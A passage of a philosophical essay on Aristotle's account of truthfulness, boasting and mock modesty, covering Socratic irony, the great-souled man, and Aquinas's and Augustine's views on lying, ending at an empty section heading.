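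### Why is it in better taste?

Aristotle says that leaning towards understatement seems in better taste "because exaggerations are wearisome". The Greek for "in better taste", *emmelesteron*, is a musical word meaning something like "more in tune", and he uses related words for tasteful joking in the next chapter. This reason is surprising in a chapter on truth, because not boring one's company looks like a matter of pleasantness, which Aristotle assigns to wit and friendliness.

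The reason is also not enough to support the conclusion. If exaggerations are wearisome, a man should avoid them, but he can do that by stating exactly what he has done, so he would need another reason to say less.

One explanation is that people often don't know the exact truth about themselves. A wrestler knows how many contests he has won, but he may be unsure how good he is. Thomas Aquinas, in his commentary on the treatise, takes Aristotle to mean that when the exact truth is hard to state, the truthful man prefers to understate it. An old soldier who thinks he fought in somewhere between eight and twelve battles would say "eight or so". This makes the understatement fairly innocent, though if he always picks the bottom of the range, his estimates will usually be too low.

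Another explanation draws on Aristotle's advice about hitting the mean in *Nicomachean Ethics* II.9. Since the mean is very hard to hit, he says, we should settle for the lesser evil and watch for the errors we are easily drawn into. He ends by advising us to incline sometimes towards the excess and sometimes towards the deficiency, using the same verb that he later uses for the truthful man's lean. Suppose a man who enjoys praise tends to add two victories when he talks about his career. If he aims two too low, he will give the true number. But this advice suits someone who is still acquiring the virtue, since a settled lover of truth should have little vanity left to correct.

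The truthful person may also lean towards understatement for his listeners' sake. A stranger who hears a man claim ten victories usually can't check, so a true claim may weary him as much as a false one. This explanation best accounts for Aristotle's appeal to taste, but it also makes the lean towards understatement hardest to defend, because the man knows the truth and understates it to suit his company.

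### The limits, and the Spartans' clothes

Aristotle allows understatement only in moderation, and only about matters that "do not very much force themselves on our notice". He calls people who disclaim trifling or obvious qualities *baukopanourgoi*, a compound of words for "affected" and "rogue", which Ross translates as "humbugs". A rich man who tells guests at his banquet that he can barely afford bread deceives nobody and obliges them to contradict him. A famous general who says he is bad at folding cloaks gives up no credit, since nobody admired him for that skill.

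The wording of this passage is uncertain. The Greek text has a participle that normally means "claiming", so the sentence could describe people who claim small things. Bywater, who edited the Greek, brackets the participle as doubtful, and Ross's translation, "disclaim", fits better with the surrounding lines about people who understate.

Aristotle despises people who understate their obvious qualities but calls those who understate less obvious ones attractive, even though the second group is more likely to deceive others. This is strange if falsehood is bad in itself. He may be describing only how these people strike others, which would fit his saying that they "seem" attractive.

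Sometimes, he says, this kind of denial looks like boasting, "like the Spartan dress; for both excess and great deficiency are boastful". The Spartans were known for their plain, cheap clothes. A Spartan who really lived austerely would not fit Aristotle's definition of a boaster, because his clothes would give a true impression of him. The example makes more sense if Aristotle means Athenians who copied Spartan fashions, and *Of Truthfulness* translates the phrase as dressing like a Spartan. But the Greek phrase is only "the dress of the Spartans". Aristotle may have thought the Spartans themselves less austere than they looked, since he complains in his *Politics* that their laws made them greedy for money.

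Aquinas explains in *Question 113. Irony* of his *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent translation) how an understatement can also be a boast. "Irony" here means mock modesty. A man may wear shabby clothes to seem holy. He understates his wealth and overstates his holiness, so he is both mock-modest and boastful, and Aquinas thinks this makes his sin more serious. Aquinas compares him to the men in Matthew's Gospel who disfigure their faces so that others will see they are fasting. He also reports that Augustine refused to own clothes that were too costly or too shabby, because people seek glory through both.

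### Can an exact point be a mean?

In question 109 of the same part of the *Summa*, on truth as a virtue, Aquinas sets out several objections before giving his own view. One is that truth has no excess, because the more a person tells the truth, the better. Another is that calling four "five" is no more false than calling it "three", so a truthful person has no reason to prefer the lower error. A third is that a virtue leans towards an extreme only when it lies nearer to that extreme, as courage lies nearer to daring than to timidity, whereas truth is a kind of equality and so sits at an exact point, no nearer to either side.

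In *Defending the Doctrine of the Mean Against Counterexamples*, Colgrove (2024) answers the philosopher Christian Miller's modern version of the first objection. Miller defines honesty roughly as a reliable disposition, from good motives, not to intentionally distort the facts as one sees them. As Colgrove sets out the problem, a scale of accuracy runs from complete misrepresentation to perfect representation, and the honest person is already at the perfect end, so there seems to be no vice of excess. Miller thinks people who tell others too much lack tact or discretion, not honesty.

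This objection concerns honesty in general and applies less easily to Aristotle's chapter. Suppose a man has won ten contests. Whether he claims twelve victories or eight, he is off by two. On a scale that measures only the size of the error, a perfectly accurate claim is at the end, because the error cannot be smaller than zero. But if overstatement counts as positive and understatement as negative, the two claims are at +2 and −2, and the truth is at 0 between them. Aristotle's boaster and mock-modest person err in these opposite directions, so his virtue has a vice on each side.

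The truth doesn't have to be halfway between what the boaster and the mock-modest man claim. If each has ten victories, and the boaster claims thirty while the mock-modest man claims eight, the halfway point is nineteen, which is false. Aristotle allows for this in Book II, where he says that if ten pounds of food are too much for an athlete and two are too little, the trainer should not necessarily order six.

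A critic could reply that this makes it too easy for something to count as a mean. The correct length of a plank also lies between too long and too short, but measuring it correctly is not a virtue of character. Truthfulness has a better claim because Aristotle connects its two opposing errors with different desires. The boaster may want glory or money, while the mock-modest person wants to avoid display. A man ashamed of his boasting can therefore overcorrect by belittling himself, and he needs to know that this is a fault too.

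Colgrove defends the doctrine differently, by looking for a vice of excess for honesty as a whole. He considers people who tell the truth too reliably, share too much, or are too precise, such as a doctor who says "glioblastoma" to a patient who would understand only "brain tumour". He decides that none of these traits is incompatible with honesty in itself, and settles on excessive concern not to distort the truth. His example is a nurse who runs an HIV test on a patient by mistake. Before he can give her the result, she says she doesn't want to know it, but he is so obsessed with not distorting the truth that he tells her it is positive.

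Miller could say that the nurse is honest but unkind. Colgrove answers that Miller himself requires an honest person to have good motives, and an obsession is not a good motive. Colgrove is surely right that the nurse has a fault. It is less clear that the fault is too much concern not to distort the truth, because the nurse could have kept quiet without distorting anything. Colgrove seems to have confused withholding a fact with misrepresenting it, which Aquinas distinguishes when he explains why the truthful person leans towards understatement.

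Some philosophers would give up the doctrine of the mean. Koehn, in *The Archer and Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean*, quotes Bernard Williams's verdict that it "is better forgotten", partly because Williams finds its analytical model unhelpful, and reports that Jonathan Barnes considers it a failure in both theory and practice. The charge of unhelpfulness is weaker for truthfulness than for most virtues. A soldier told to fear neither too much nor too little still doesn't know how much to fear, but a man with ten victories who is told to claim neither more nor less than he has knows which number to give if he gives one, though not whether to bring the subject up.

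### Aquinas on withholding and denying

Aquinas answers that truthfulness is a mean in two respects. First, what the truthful person says is a mean between overstating and understating the facts. Second, he speaks when and as he ought, neither revealing his affairs at the wrong time nor hiding them when he ought to reveal them. Aquinas therefore thinks it wrong to praise oneself without good reason, even truthfully, or to publicise one's sins to no purpose.

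This answers the objection that more truth is always better. A man at a funeral who describes each of his ten victories says nothing false, but he still goes wrong. Aristotle has no place for him among the three characters of chapter 7, since both of the faulty ones misrepresent themselves. But in Book II Aristotle says that hitting the mean involves acting at the right time, towards the right people and in the right manner, so Aquinas is applying Aristotle's general doctrine.

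Aquinas explains the lean towards understatement by distinguishing two ways of saying less. A person may leave some of his good qualities unmentioned, such as his learning or holiness. The truthful person says less in this way, which Aquinas says does not violate the truth because the lesser is contained in the greater. A person may also deny a quality he has, but this is false, so it does not belong to the virtue. Aquinas adds that restraint pleases people because those who say less about themselves seem to defer to others, while those who exaggerate seem to want to surpass everyone else.

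One objector argues that the truthful person should lean towards overstatement, because someone who says less than the truth denies part of it, whereas someone who says more keeps the truth and adds to it. A wrestler with ten victories who claims twelve has at least included the ten. But withholding part of the truth is different from denying it, and the wrestler could leave out two victories without denying them.

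Aquinas is strict about false denials, even modest ones. In New Advent's translation, he discusses the prophet Amos, who said "I am not a prophet". He suggests that the statement was true because Amos meant he was not a prophet by birth, since he did not come from a family of prophets. He also quotes Augustine, who says that a man who lies out of humility becomes a sinner by lying, if he was not one already.

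Aquinas's rule is probably better than the one in Aristotle's text, but it only partly works as an interpretation of Aristotle. It makes the truthful man consistent, because he can stay silent about a victory and still be accurate. However, Aristotle says that the truthful man leans away from the truth, and a man who leaves something unmentioned does not obviously depart from it.

### Ten victories

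Suppose a wrestler has entered ten contests and won them all. Someone asks about his record, and he might give any of four answers.

| What he says | Is it literally true? | What the listener will probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "I have won some." | Yes | He has lost some too |
| "I have won five." | Yes, if "five" means at least five | He has won exactly five |
| "I have won only five." | No | He has won exactly five |
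| "I have won none." | No | He has never won |

By Aquinas's distinction, the last two answers are clearly mock modesty, since "only five" denies five of his victories and "none" denies all ten. "Some" and "five" seem acceptable, because anyone who has won ten contests has won some, and has won five.

The philosopher H. P. Grice gives a reason to doubt this. Colgrove quotes his "maxim of quantity", which asks speakers to be "as informative as is required for the current purposes of the exchange" and no more so. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is following the maxim, so "some" often suggests "not all". The listener reasons that the wrestler knows his own record, and that "all" would have been more informative and just as easy to say. Since he said "some", he presumably could not truthfully say "all". In the same way, "five" suggests "no more than five".

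Grice distinguishes what a speaker suggests in this way from what he says by asking whether he can take it back without contradicting himself. The wrestler can say, "I have won some, in fact all of them," but not, "I have won only five, in fact ten." So withholding differs from denying, as Aquinas thought. Linguists disagree about whether "five" by itself means "at least five" or "exactly five". If it means "exactly five", then "I have won five" is false when the wrestler has won ten.

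Even on the more generous meaning, the claim that the lesser is contained in the greater proves less than Aquinas needs. Ten victories include five, but a man who has won ten and leads others to believe he has won exactly five has caused a false belief. Aristotle's truthful person should care about this, because if a man can boast by hanging up a shield, he can also belittle himself with a carefully chosen true sentence.

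Aquinas can accommodate this through his point about when and how to speak. Grice's maxim depends on the purpose of the conversation, so the same answer can mislead one person and not another. If a fellow guest only wants to know whether the wrestler is a beginner, "I have won some" answers his question, and he probably won't infer anything about defeats. If a trainer choosing a man to represent the city asks for his record, the wrestler should say "ten", because "I have won five" hides something he ought to reveal. When nobody needs the number, it is safer to give none than to give a smaller one.

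### Which fault is worse?

Aquinas usually considers denying one's good qualities a lesser fault than boasting. In New Advent's translation, he grants that the two are equal as lies, since both misrepresent the speaker, and so agrees on this point with the objector who compared "five" and "three". But their motives usually differ. Boasting mostly comes from a desire for gain or honour, while mock modesty comes from a reluctance, even if excessive, to annoy others by raising oneself above them. In question 109, he adds that claiming what one lacks is more dangerous and more annoying than denying what one has.

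Aristotle allows an exception for people who belittle themselves to deceive cunningly, and says that mock modesty is then the worse fault. He gives no example, but suppose the wrestler tells a stranger that he has never won a contest, lets the stranger bet fifty drachmas on a match, and throws him in a minute. The wrestler has understated his ability for money, a motive that Aristotle says people do not suspect in the mock-modest. The ranking of the two vices therefore depends on motives that usually but not necessarily go with them.

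The argument from danger has exceptions too. Hiding a skill can harm people who would otherwise have asked for help, just as falsely claiming one can harm those who rely on it. Suppose a passenger falls ill at sea, and a doctor on board, who dislikes putting himself forward, says he knows nothing about medicine. Aquinas's exception for cunning does not apply to him, since he doesn't want to profit from the deception. He may still do far more harm than a man who boasts on the pier about money he doesn't have.

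## Was Socrates mock-modest, and may a great-souled person be?

Socrates is the only mock-modest person Aristotle names in the chapter. Athens executed him in 399 BCE, fifteen years before Aristotle was born, so Aristotle knew him only from other people's accounts. In Ross's translation, Aristotle says that mock-modest people disclaim "qualities which bring reputation", "as Socrates used to do" (1127b25–26). The remark is fairly kind, since he has just called such people more attractive than boasters. But the word *eirōn* was an insult in the oldest Greek texts that contain it, which were written about seventy years earlier.

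### From insult to minor fault

The earliest examples, in the comedies of Aristophanes, have nothing to do with modesty. In *Clouds*, first staged in 423 BCE, an old man lists the names people will call him once he has learned the sophists' tricks of argument, and *eirōn* is among the words for slippery characters. In *Wasps*, from the following year, a son has locked his father in the house. The father offers to take the donkey to market, hoping to get out himself, and a slave remarks on how slyly (*eirōnikōs*, the adverb from *eirōn*) he has dropped his bait.

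David Wolfsdorf's *In Aristophanes and Plato* examines every use of the word by both writers and compares the *eirōn* to a fox that lies still, as if asleep, until its prey comes close. An *eirōn* makes himself look harmless or friendly to gain at somebody else's expense. Wolfsdorf refines Melissa Lane's 2006 argument that *eirōneia* in classical Greek means deceiving people by feigning and should not be translated as "irony". Someone who ironically calls an ugly painting gorgeous usually wants his friends to see that he doesn't mean it, whereas an *eirōn* fails as soon as anyone sees through him.

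The comparison with the fox suits the best-known accusation against Socrates. In Plato's *Republic* (337a), Socrates has been questioning people about justice and says he cannot answer the question himself. Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, calls this Socrates' usual *eirōneia* and says he had warned the others that Socrates would do anything rather than answer. He thinks Socrates is hiding an answer so that he can criticize other people's without risking his own.

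Theophrastus begins his *Characters* with the *eirōn* and portrays him as thoroughly unpleasant. He pretends he didn't hear what he heard or see what he saw, and claims not to remember what he agreed to. He praises people to their faces and attacks them behind their backs. A closing comment, which may be a later addition, advises readers to avoid such men more carefully than adders.

Vlastos, in *Socratic Irony*, observes that the *eirōn* deliberately misrepresents himself in both Theophrastus and Aristotle, but is odious in Theophrastus and amiable in Aristotle. Theophrastus's *eirōn* hides his opinions and commitments to suit himself. Aristotle's is amiable because he plays down his good qualities instead, and people suppose that he does it to avoid display. Aristotle also uses the term in its harsher sense in his *Rhetoric*, where he warns that quiet, dissembling and unscrupulous enemies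 are the most dangerous, and elsewhere treats *eirōneia* as a sign of contempt.

Narcy (2001), in *Qu'est-ce que l'ironie socratique ?*, denies that Aristotle is being kind to Socrates. He argues that Plato and Aristotle always use the word unfavourably when they apply it to Socrates, and that it probably means evasion, such as dodging one's turn to answer. He also retranslates Aristotle's sentence about Socrates. In Aristotle's logical works, *endoxa* means "accepted opinions", and the verb that Ross translates as "disclaim" means refusing to grant a premise. Narcy therefore takes the sentence to mean that people like Socrates refuse to accept what everyone believes. In Plato's *Gorgias*, for example, Socrates won't grant that a successful tyrant is happy.

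This translation does not suit the chapter. Aristotle has already used *endoxa* there for what a boaster claims, and nobody boasts by laying claim to accepted opinions. He has also used a closely related verb for the mock-modest person's denial of what he has. When he says that mock-modest people "too" are concerned with *endoxa*, he is comparing them with boasters, so he must mean esteemed qualities in both cases. Narcy is right, however, that Aristotle blames the *eirōn*.

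### Did Socrates have the wisdom he denied?

Socrates can serve as Aristotle's example of mock-modesty only if he had the quality he disclaimed, since a man who disclaims a quality he lacks is being truthful. Aristotle does not name the quality, but he presumably means wisdom, which Socrates was famous for saying he lacked.

Plato's *Apology*, a version of the speech Socrates made at his trial, gives a different picture. Socrates tells the jury that the oracle at Delphi had declared that nobody was wiser than he. This puzzled him, because he was not aware of being wise, so he questioned people with a reputation for wisdom and found that they thought they knew things they did not know. He concluded that he was wiser than they were only because he did not make that mistake. Socrates seems here to be reporting what he found, including his own small advantage, much as Aristotle's truthful person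 would, rather than belittling himself.

Socrates also explains why people don't believe him. When he refutes someone, the bystanders assume that he must know the subject himself (23a). This does not follow, since a passenger who doesn't know the way to a harbour can still notice that the helmsman has given two different directions for it. Later in the speech, Socrates says that he cannot live quietly because that would mean disobeying the god, and he expects the jury to think he is being an *eirōn* (38a).

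Wolfsdorf, in *The Irony of Socrates*, explains Thrasymachus's accusation in a similar way. He thinks that Socrates sincerely denies having ethical knowledge, but that the denial looks like pretence to people who do not realise how hard Socrates thinks such knowledge is to get. They see him easily refute others and suspect that he is keeping the answers to himself.

Warren (2013), in *Towards Redefining Socratic Irony*, argues that Socrates cannot literally mean that he knows nothing, because a man who knows nothing could not know that he knows nothing. Socrates also says in the *Apology* (29b) that he knows it is evil and disgraceful to do wrong and to disobey a superior. These are good objections to the claim that he knows nothing at all. But when Socrates compares himself with the politician he questioned, he makes the narrower claim that neither of them knows anything "fine and good"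 (21d). A person can know that theft is wrong without being able to say what justice is, and in Plato's early dialogues Socrates usually asks for that kind of definition.

Vlastos thinks that Socrates both means and does not mean his denial of knowledge, and calls this "complex irony". Socrates has no moral knowledge if knowledge requires certainty, but he has a good deal if it requires only a true belief that he can defend under his own method of questioning. Vlastos takes a simpler example from Xenophon, another writer who knew Socrates. Xenophon's Socrates says he is proud of being a procurer, which is false in the usual sense. But he explains that he means someone who makes people attractive to those whose company they will keep, and in that sense it is true. Gottlieb (1992), in *The Complexity of Socratic Irony*, summarises Vlastos as holding that Socrates' irony involves no hint of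 deception.

Vlastos needs evidence that Greeks of the time could use *eirōneia* for something other than deceit. He compares the word to the English "pretend". A swindler who pretends that a piece of glass is a diamond deceives his customers, but children who pretend that coloured chips are money deceive nobody. A handbook of rhetoric, probably from the fourth century BCE, supports him by giving "calling things by contrary names" as one meaning of *eirōneia*. In its example, a speaker refers to "those good people" while saying that they have done great harm to the city's allies.

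His other main example, from Plato's *Gorgias* (489d–e), is less convincing. Socrates asks his opponent Callicles to teach him more gently, Callicles accuses him of *eirōneia*, and Socrates returns the accusation. Vlastos thinks each man is only complaining of mockery. But as Wolfsdorf points out, Callicles had earlier professed concern for Socrates while attacking his way of life. Socrates may therefore be accusing Callicles of feigning friendliness as the fox would.

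Even if Vlastos is right about Socrates, Aristotle's example fails, because Socrates would be denying only a certainty that he really lacks, not disclaiming something he has, and he would not be trying to deceive anyone. Vlastos accepts that Aristotle nevertheless portrays Socrates as a dissembler. A listener who uses "knowledge" in the ordinary way and hears Socrates say that he has none about justice may still wrongly conclude that Socrates has no settled views about it.

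Aristotle describes Socrates' denial of knowledge differently elsewhere. In a passage of the *Sophistical Refutations* that Narcy quotes, Aristotle says that Socrates asked questions but did not answer them, because he acknowledged that he did not know. The *Ethics* uses the same Greek verb for the truthful person, who acknowledges what he has. This is slight evidence, because the verb is common, but it suggests that Aristotle could also take the denial as an honest admission.

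On Plato's evidence, Socrates was probably not mock-modest by Aristotle's definition. If he sincerely underrated his wisdom, he was mistaken about himself, not pretending. Aristotle may have chosen him simply because he was well known for *eirōneia*. If so, the example was a poor one, but the definition does not depend on it.

### The great-souled person and the many

Four chapters before his account of truthfulness, Aristotle describes the great-souled person (*megalopsychos*), who thinks himself worthy of great things and is. Such a person must be good, and Aristotle says that greatness in every virtue seems to belong to him. He is open about whom he loves and hates, because hiding it would mean caring less for truth than for what people think. In Ross's translation, he is "given to telling the truth", with one exception, for when he "speaks in irony to the vulgar" (1124b30–31). "Irony"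 translates *eirōneia*, "the vulgar" translates *hoi polloi* (the many), and "given to telling the truth" translates *alētheutikos*, Aristotle's word for the truthful person in chapter 7.

Aristotle seems to say that the great-souled man, who has every virtue, practises mock-modesty, which Aristotle later classes as a vice. Suppose a fishmonger asks the best general in Athens about last year's victory. The general might say, in an obviously joking tone, that he slept through the battle. He might say "I was there", which is true but leaves out that he commanded the army. Or he might say that anyone could have drawn up the plan, knowing that few people could. Each answer corresponds to a different explanation of the passage.

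If the general is joking, *eirōneia* has two senses, and the great-souled person's kind is closer to modern irony than to mock modesty. The rhetorical handbook shows that such a sense existed. The *Rhetoric* connects *eirōneia* with contempt, and Aristotle says the great-souled person speaks freely because he is contemptuous. But it matters who is supposed to see the joke, a question Lane raises about irony in general in *Reconsidering socratic irony* (2010). If the fishmonger sees it, the general has not departed from the truth, so Aristotle had no need to make an exception for him. If only the general's friends see it, the fishmonger has been deceived. This explanation also means that Aristotle changes the sense of the word within four chapters without telling the reader.

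Chen (2023) reports in *Augustine, Aristotle, and Franciscans on lying* that Gerald Odonis, a Franciscan who wrote a commentary on the *Ethics* in Toulouse between 1322 and 1325, holds that the great-souled person uses *eirōneia* without expressly lying. Like Aquinas, Odonis allows a man to mention only part of what he has, as long as he does not deny the rest, so he would prefer "I was there".

This explanation has some support in the text. Aristotle says a little later that the great-souled person does not talk about himself, because he does not care to be praised. The sentence about *eirōneia* is also partly about openness, so Aristotle might mean only that such a person is frank with his equals and reserved with everyone else. But in chapter 7 Aristotle defines the mock-modest person as one who disclaims or belittles what he has, and a man who keeps quiet about his command does neither.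 Chen adds that Odonis never says where the great-souled person's *eirōneia* ends and the deceitful kind begins. The fishmonger, for example, might well conclude from "I was there" that the general was an ordinary soldier.

*The Riddle of the Great-souled eiron* (*Elenchos*, 2023) looks for the source of the difficulty in politics, arguing that Aristotle was trying to reconcile aristocratic values with democratic reality. The two might conflict because an Athenian general had to win election and could face trial before ordinary citizens, so he had good reason not to tell them how much better he was. This may explain why Aristotle wanted an exception, but it does not show that he was entitled to one. If the general plays himself down to keep his post, he cares more about what people think than about the truth, and Aristotle has just said that a great-souled person will not do that. To qualify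 for the exception, the general therefore needs a better motive than his own safety.

Aristotle suggests an explanation a few lines earlier (1124b18–23). The great-souled person is dignified towards people of high position but unassuming towards those of middling position. It is hard to outdo the powerful, but lording it over humble people is as vulgar as using one's strength against the weak. The general could therefore tell the fishmonger that anyone might have drawn up the plan, to avoid making him feel small. On this explanation, *eirōneia* means the same in both chapters, and Aristotle permits the great-souled person to use it in moderation for a decent reason.

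This explanation fits the text best. It shows why Aristotle makes an exception to truth-telling, which Odonis's does not, and it doesn't need a second meaning for the word. It also agrees with chapter 7, where the truthful person leans towards understatement and people who use mock modesty in moderation seem attractive. The vice is a settled state of character, so a man who understates himself to one kind of listener for a good reason does not necessarily have it. The permission would be fairly narrow, because Aristotle scorns people who deny what is obvious. If the whole city knows that a general won the battle, he cannot say that he did nothing, though he can play down a plan that few people know was his.

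The main problem with this explanation is that it allows a good man to say false things about himself. Aristotle says that falsehood is bad in itself, so if the explanation is right, he must think that consideration for others can sometimes outweigh this. He does not say so, and since "the many" are a large group, the great-souled person might understate himself to most of the people he meets. Aristotle also does not say that the motive is consideration. A reader who thinks it is contempt can point out that Aristotle calls the great-souled person contemptuous in the same sentence, although there he gives contempt as the reason for frankness, not for *eirōneia*.

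### Was Socrates great-souled?

In *Posterior Analytics* II.13, part of a treatise on scientific knowledge, Aristotle uses greatness of soul to show how to look for a definition, by asking what great-souled people have in common. Alcibiades, Achilles and Ajax could not bear insults. Alcibiades went to war, Achilles raged and Ajax killed himself. Lysander and Socrates were unaffected by good or bad fortune. If the two groups have something in common, that is greatness of soul, and if they don't, there are two kinds of it.

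Vlastos notes that Aristotle connects Socrates with greatness of soul because Socrates was indifferent to fortune, not because of his *eirōneia*. Howland (2002), in *Aristotle's Great-Souled Man*, goes further and argues that for Aristotle the true great-souled man is Socrates. If he is right, Socrates is both Aristotle's example of mock modesty and a great-souled person, whom Aristotle allows to be mock-modest at times. Aristotle would then naturally treat Socrates' mock modesty gently.

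The passage in the *Posterior Analytics* is weak support for this, because Aristotle is explaining a method there and does not settle on a definition. Socrates also differs in some ways from the great-souled person of the *Ethics*, who walks slowly, is concerned above all with honour and prefers beautiful possessions to useful ones. Socrates went barefoot in all weathers, and the other soldiers in Plato's *Symposium* think he is showing contempt for them when he walks barefoot over ice on a winter campaign. Narcy suspects that Aristotle had Socrates in mind when he said that Spartan dress can look like boasting, but Aristotle does not mention him there.

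Socrates comes closest to the great-souled person in the *Apology*, when he has to propose his own penalty after the jury convicts him. He says he deserves meals at public expense, an honour Athens gave to Olympic victors (36d). He is speaking to several hundred ordinary citizens, the kind of people with whom Aristotle's great-souled person would use *eirōneia*, but he tells them plainly what he thinks he is worth.

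## Is the chapter about lying in general, or only about how one presents oneself?

A corn merchant believes that a grain ship docked this morning. He tells his customers that it has not arrived, because the price will fall once they know. He is lying, but he has not claimed a quality he lacks or denied one he has, so he is neither a boaster nor mock-modest. On a narrow reading of Aristotle's chapter, truthfulness covers only what people claim about themselves, and the merchant's lie is a different kind of fault. On a broad reading, truthfulness is honesty in general, and boasting and mock modesty are just the kinds of dishonesty Aristotle chose to discuss.

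### What Aristotle's wording supports

The definitions favour the narrow reading, since they describe all three characters by what they say or show about what they have. The last line of the chapter also favours it, because Aristotle names the boaster as the truthful man's opposite, and a writer on honesty in general would more naturally have named the liar. Some English versions strengthen this impression. *Book 4* calls the boaster "the phony person" and the man in the middle "truthful and genuine", where the Greek has only the word for "truthful".

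In a 2017 post about Donald Trump on the APA's blog, Alexander Bearden also reads the chapter narrowly and says that truthfulness in this sense is not about lying. He thought a tally of false statements was a poor guide to character, partly because a man who believes his false statements is not lying.

The broad reading relies mainly on Aristotle's remark that falsehood is bad in itself and truth noble, which he does not limit to claims about oneself. He also calls the truthful man a lover of truth, and it would be strange for such a man to care about truth only when it concerns himself.

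But a general reason can support a narrower conclusion. A book on table manners might say that a host should not mock his guests because cruelty is bad, and it would still be about table manners. Aristotle's remark that falsehood is bad may likewise serve only to explain why people blame boasters. The narrow reading therefore fits the chapter better.

If the chapter is only about how one presents oneself, Aristotle's list of virtues has a gap. A merchant who cheats his customers is unjust, and Aristotle can deal with him in Book V. But the gossip in Theophrastus who invents news of a battle isn't describing himself or cheating anyone. Aristotle would have to call the gossip's falsehood bad, yet neither truthfulness nor justice would cover it.

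Readers have to look beyond this chapter for Aristotle's view of lying in general, the subject of Jane Zembaty's 1993 article "Aristotle on Lying". One useful passage is in Book VII (1151b17–22), where Aristotle discusses Neoptolemus, a young soldier in Sophocles' *Philoctetes*. Odysseus persuades Neoptolemus to trick a wounded archer out of his bow, but Neoptolemus cannot go through with it. Aristotle says that he gave up his resolution for the sake of a noble pleasure, because he found it noble to tell the truth. The trick had little to do with claiming esteemed qualities, so Aristotle evidently thought truth-telling admirable outside boasting and mock modesty too. He does not say which virtue Neoptolemus was showing.

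### How "falsehood" became "lie"

The question became pressing in the thirteenth century because of a translation. The Greek word *pseudos* can mean either a falsehood or a lie, but Latin has separate words for these, *falsum* and *mendacium*. Robert Grosseteste, the bishop of Lincoln who translated the whole treatise into Latin in the 1240s, used *mendacium*. In his version, Aristotle's remark about falsehood became a condemnation of lying, and the boaster and the mock-modest man became two kinds of liar.

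For Latin readers, Augustine was already an authority on lying. A North African bishop who died in 430, he wrote two treatises on the subject and defined a lie as a false signification made with the will to deceive. As Chen explains, most later theologians knew the definition from Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, a twelfth-century textbook in which Lombard had changed it to a false signification "of the voice". But Aristotle says that people can be false in deeds as well as words. Many theologians dealt with this by keeping *mendacium* for speech and calling false conduct *simulatio*, or pretence.

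A larger difference between Aristotle and Augustine is over what makes something a lie. Aristotle compares what a man claims with what he has, so his two vices seem to consist in departing from the facts, whereas Augustine looks at what the speaker thinks and intends.

Saying something false and saying something one believes to be false usually go together, but suppose that the grain ship sank last night and nobody in the city knows. The merchant, who believes a rumour that it has docked, tells his customers that it hasn't arrived. He thinks this is false, but it is true. A porter who believes the same rumour tells them in good faith that the ship is in, which is false. Augustine holds that the merchant is lying and the porter is not.

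Medieval theologians agreed about the porter but disagreed about the merchant. The Franciscan Bonaventure thought the merchant's intention was enough to make him a liar. He derived the verb *mentiri*, to lie, from *contra mentem ire*, "to go against the mind", a popular but incorrect etymology. Albert the Great, Aquinas's teacher, thought that the merchant lies, because lying depends on the speaker, but that the merchant's statement is not a lie, because a lie has to be false.

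Philosophers still disagree about whether a lie must be false. Szutta, in *Does lying necessarily involve stating falsehoods*, calls Augustine's side subjectivism and says that it is the traditional view, but that several recent writers have defended objectivism, which holds that a lie must be false. Brower defends the traditional view by pointing out that lying is a voluntary act. If a lie had to be false, whether the merchant had lied would depend on the weather at sea. An objectivist can answer that the merchant tried to lie and failed, just as a man can try to poison someone and fail because he picked up the wrong bottle.

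Who is right about the word matters less for a question about virtue. *Honesty and the Truth* discusses a speaker who says that Girish was playing the trumpet last night but believes that he wasn't. Even if Girish was playing, the speaker was not being honest, because he did not intend to express the truth. The merchant was not being honest either, and the fact that the ship sank does not make his character any better. This agrees with Aristotle's view that choice makes a man a boaster, though he does not discuss true statements that the speaker thinks are false.

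### Aquinas makes boasting a kind of lie

Aquinas wanted to keep both authorities. In *Lying* (question 110 of the second half of the *Summa*'s second part, translated by Alfred Freddoso), he separates three things that usually occur together in a lie: the statement is false, the speaker intends to say something false, and he intends to deceive. Aquinas calls these material, formal and effective falsity, and says that the intention to say something false is what makes a statement a lie. The merchant therefore lies even though his statement happens to be true.

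Aquinas drops the intention to deceive from Augustine's definition, although he takes himself to be following Augustine. He says that deceiving someone completes a lie but is not part of what a lie is, just as a stone is still heavy while somebody holds it up, though heavy things naturally fall. Brower supports him with the example of a guilty defendant who believes that the judge and jury know he is guilty but will convict him only if he admits it. The defendant says "I am innocent" without hoping to deceive anybody, and he still seems to be lying.

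Aquinas interprets Lombard's "of the voice" broadly. He says that "word" in the definition of lying stands for any sign, so someone who nods to signify what he thinks is false is also lying.

He then divides lies in several ways. One is by purpose, which may be to harm, to amuse or to be useful, and the harmful lies are the worst. But he says that lying by its own nature divides into the two kinds he finds in Aristotle, boasting, which goes beyond the truth, and mock modesty, which falls short of it. He argues that truthfulness is a kind of equality between what one says and what is so, and the opposites of equality are more and less.

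The division into saying "more" and saying "less" than the truth fits a wrestler who adds to his victories or subtracts from them, but it fits other lies badly. If a scout reports five thousand enemy soldiers when he saw three thousand, he has gone beyond the truth, but it would be odd to call him boastful. If a boy sends a stranger left when he knows that the harbour is on the right, he has said neither too much nor too little. Chen thinks that Aquinas gets the two authorities to agree by dropping the self-regarding part of Aristotle's definition, and this looks correct. Without that part, "more" and "less" no longer sort all lies into two kinds.

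Some boasting also involves no lie. *Of Boasting*, question 112 in the same part of the *Summa*, opens with an objection about the Persian king Ahasuerus, who gave a great feast to show off riches he really had. So in ordinary speech, lying and boasting overlap, but neither includes all of the other.

### Why people owe each other the truth

In *Question 109*, Aquinas treats truthfulness as a virtue attached to justice. Both virtues concern other people, since a man who shows what he is like shows it to somebody. Both also establish an equality, justice between a payment and a debt, and truthfulness between a man's words or other signs and the facts about him. They differ in the kind of debt, since a borrower owes his creditor money by law, while people owe one another the truth morally, as a matter of decency.

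One objection is that telling the truth does not seem to give anybody his due. Aquinas answers that human beings are social animals, who naturally owe each other whatever society needs to last. People could not live together unless they believed one another, so they owe each other the truth.

Aristotle offers nothing like this argument in his chapter, where he sets justice aside. Aquinas notices the difference and keeps part of Aristotle's boundary between truthfulness and justice. He counts giving true evidence in court as an act of justice, and not directly of truthfulness, because the witness mainly intends to give another person his due.

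The argument from trust is good, but it supports a much wider virtue than the one Aquinas has defined. In a town where everyone was exact about his own merits but lied freely about prices, roads and the weather, nobody could safely buy corn or ask the way to the harbour. If people owe each other the truth because they have to live together, they owe it about many things besides themselves.

### Does every statement describe the speaker?

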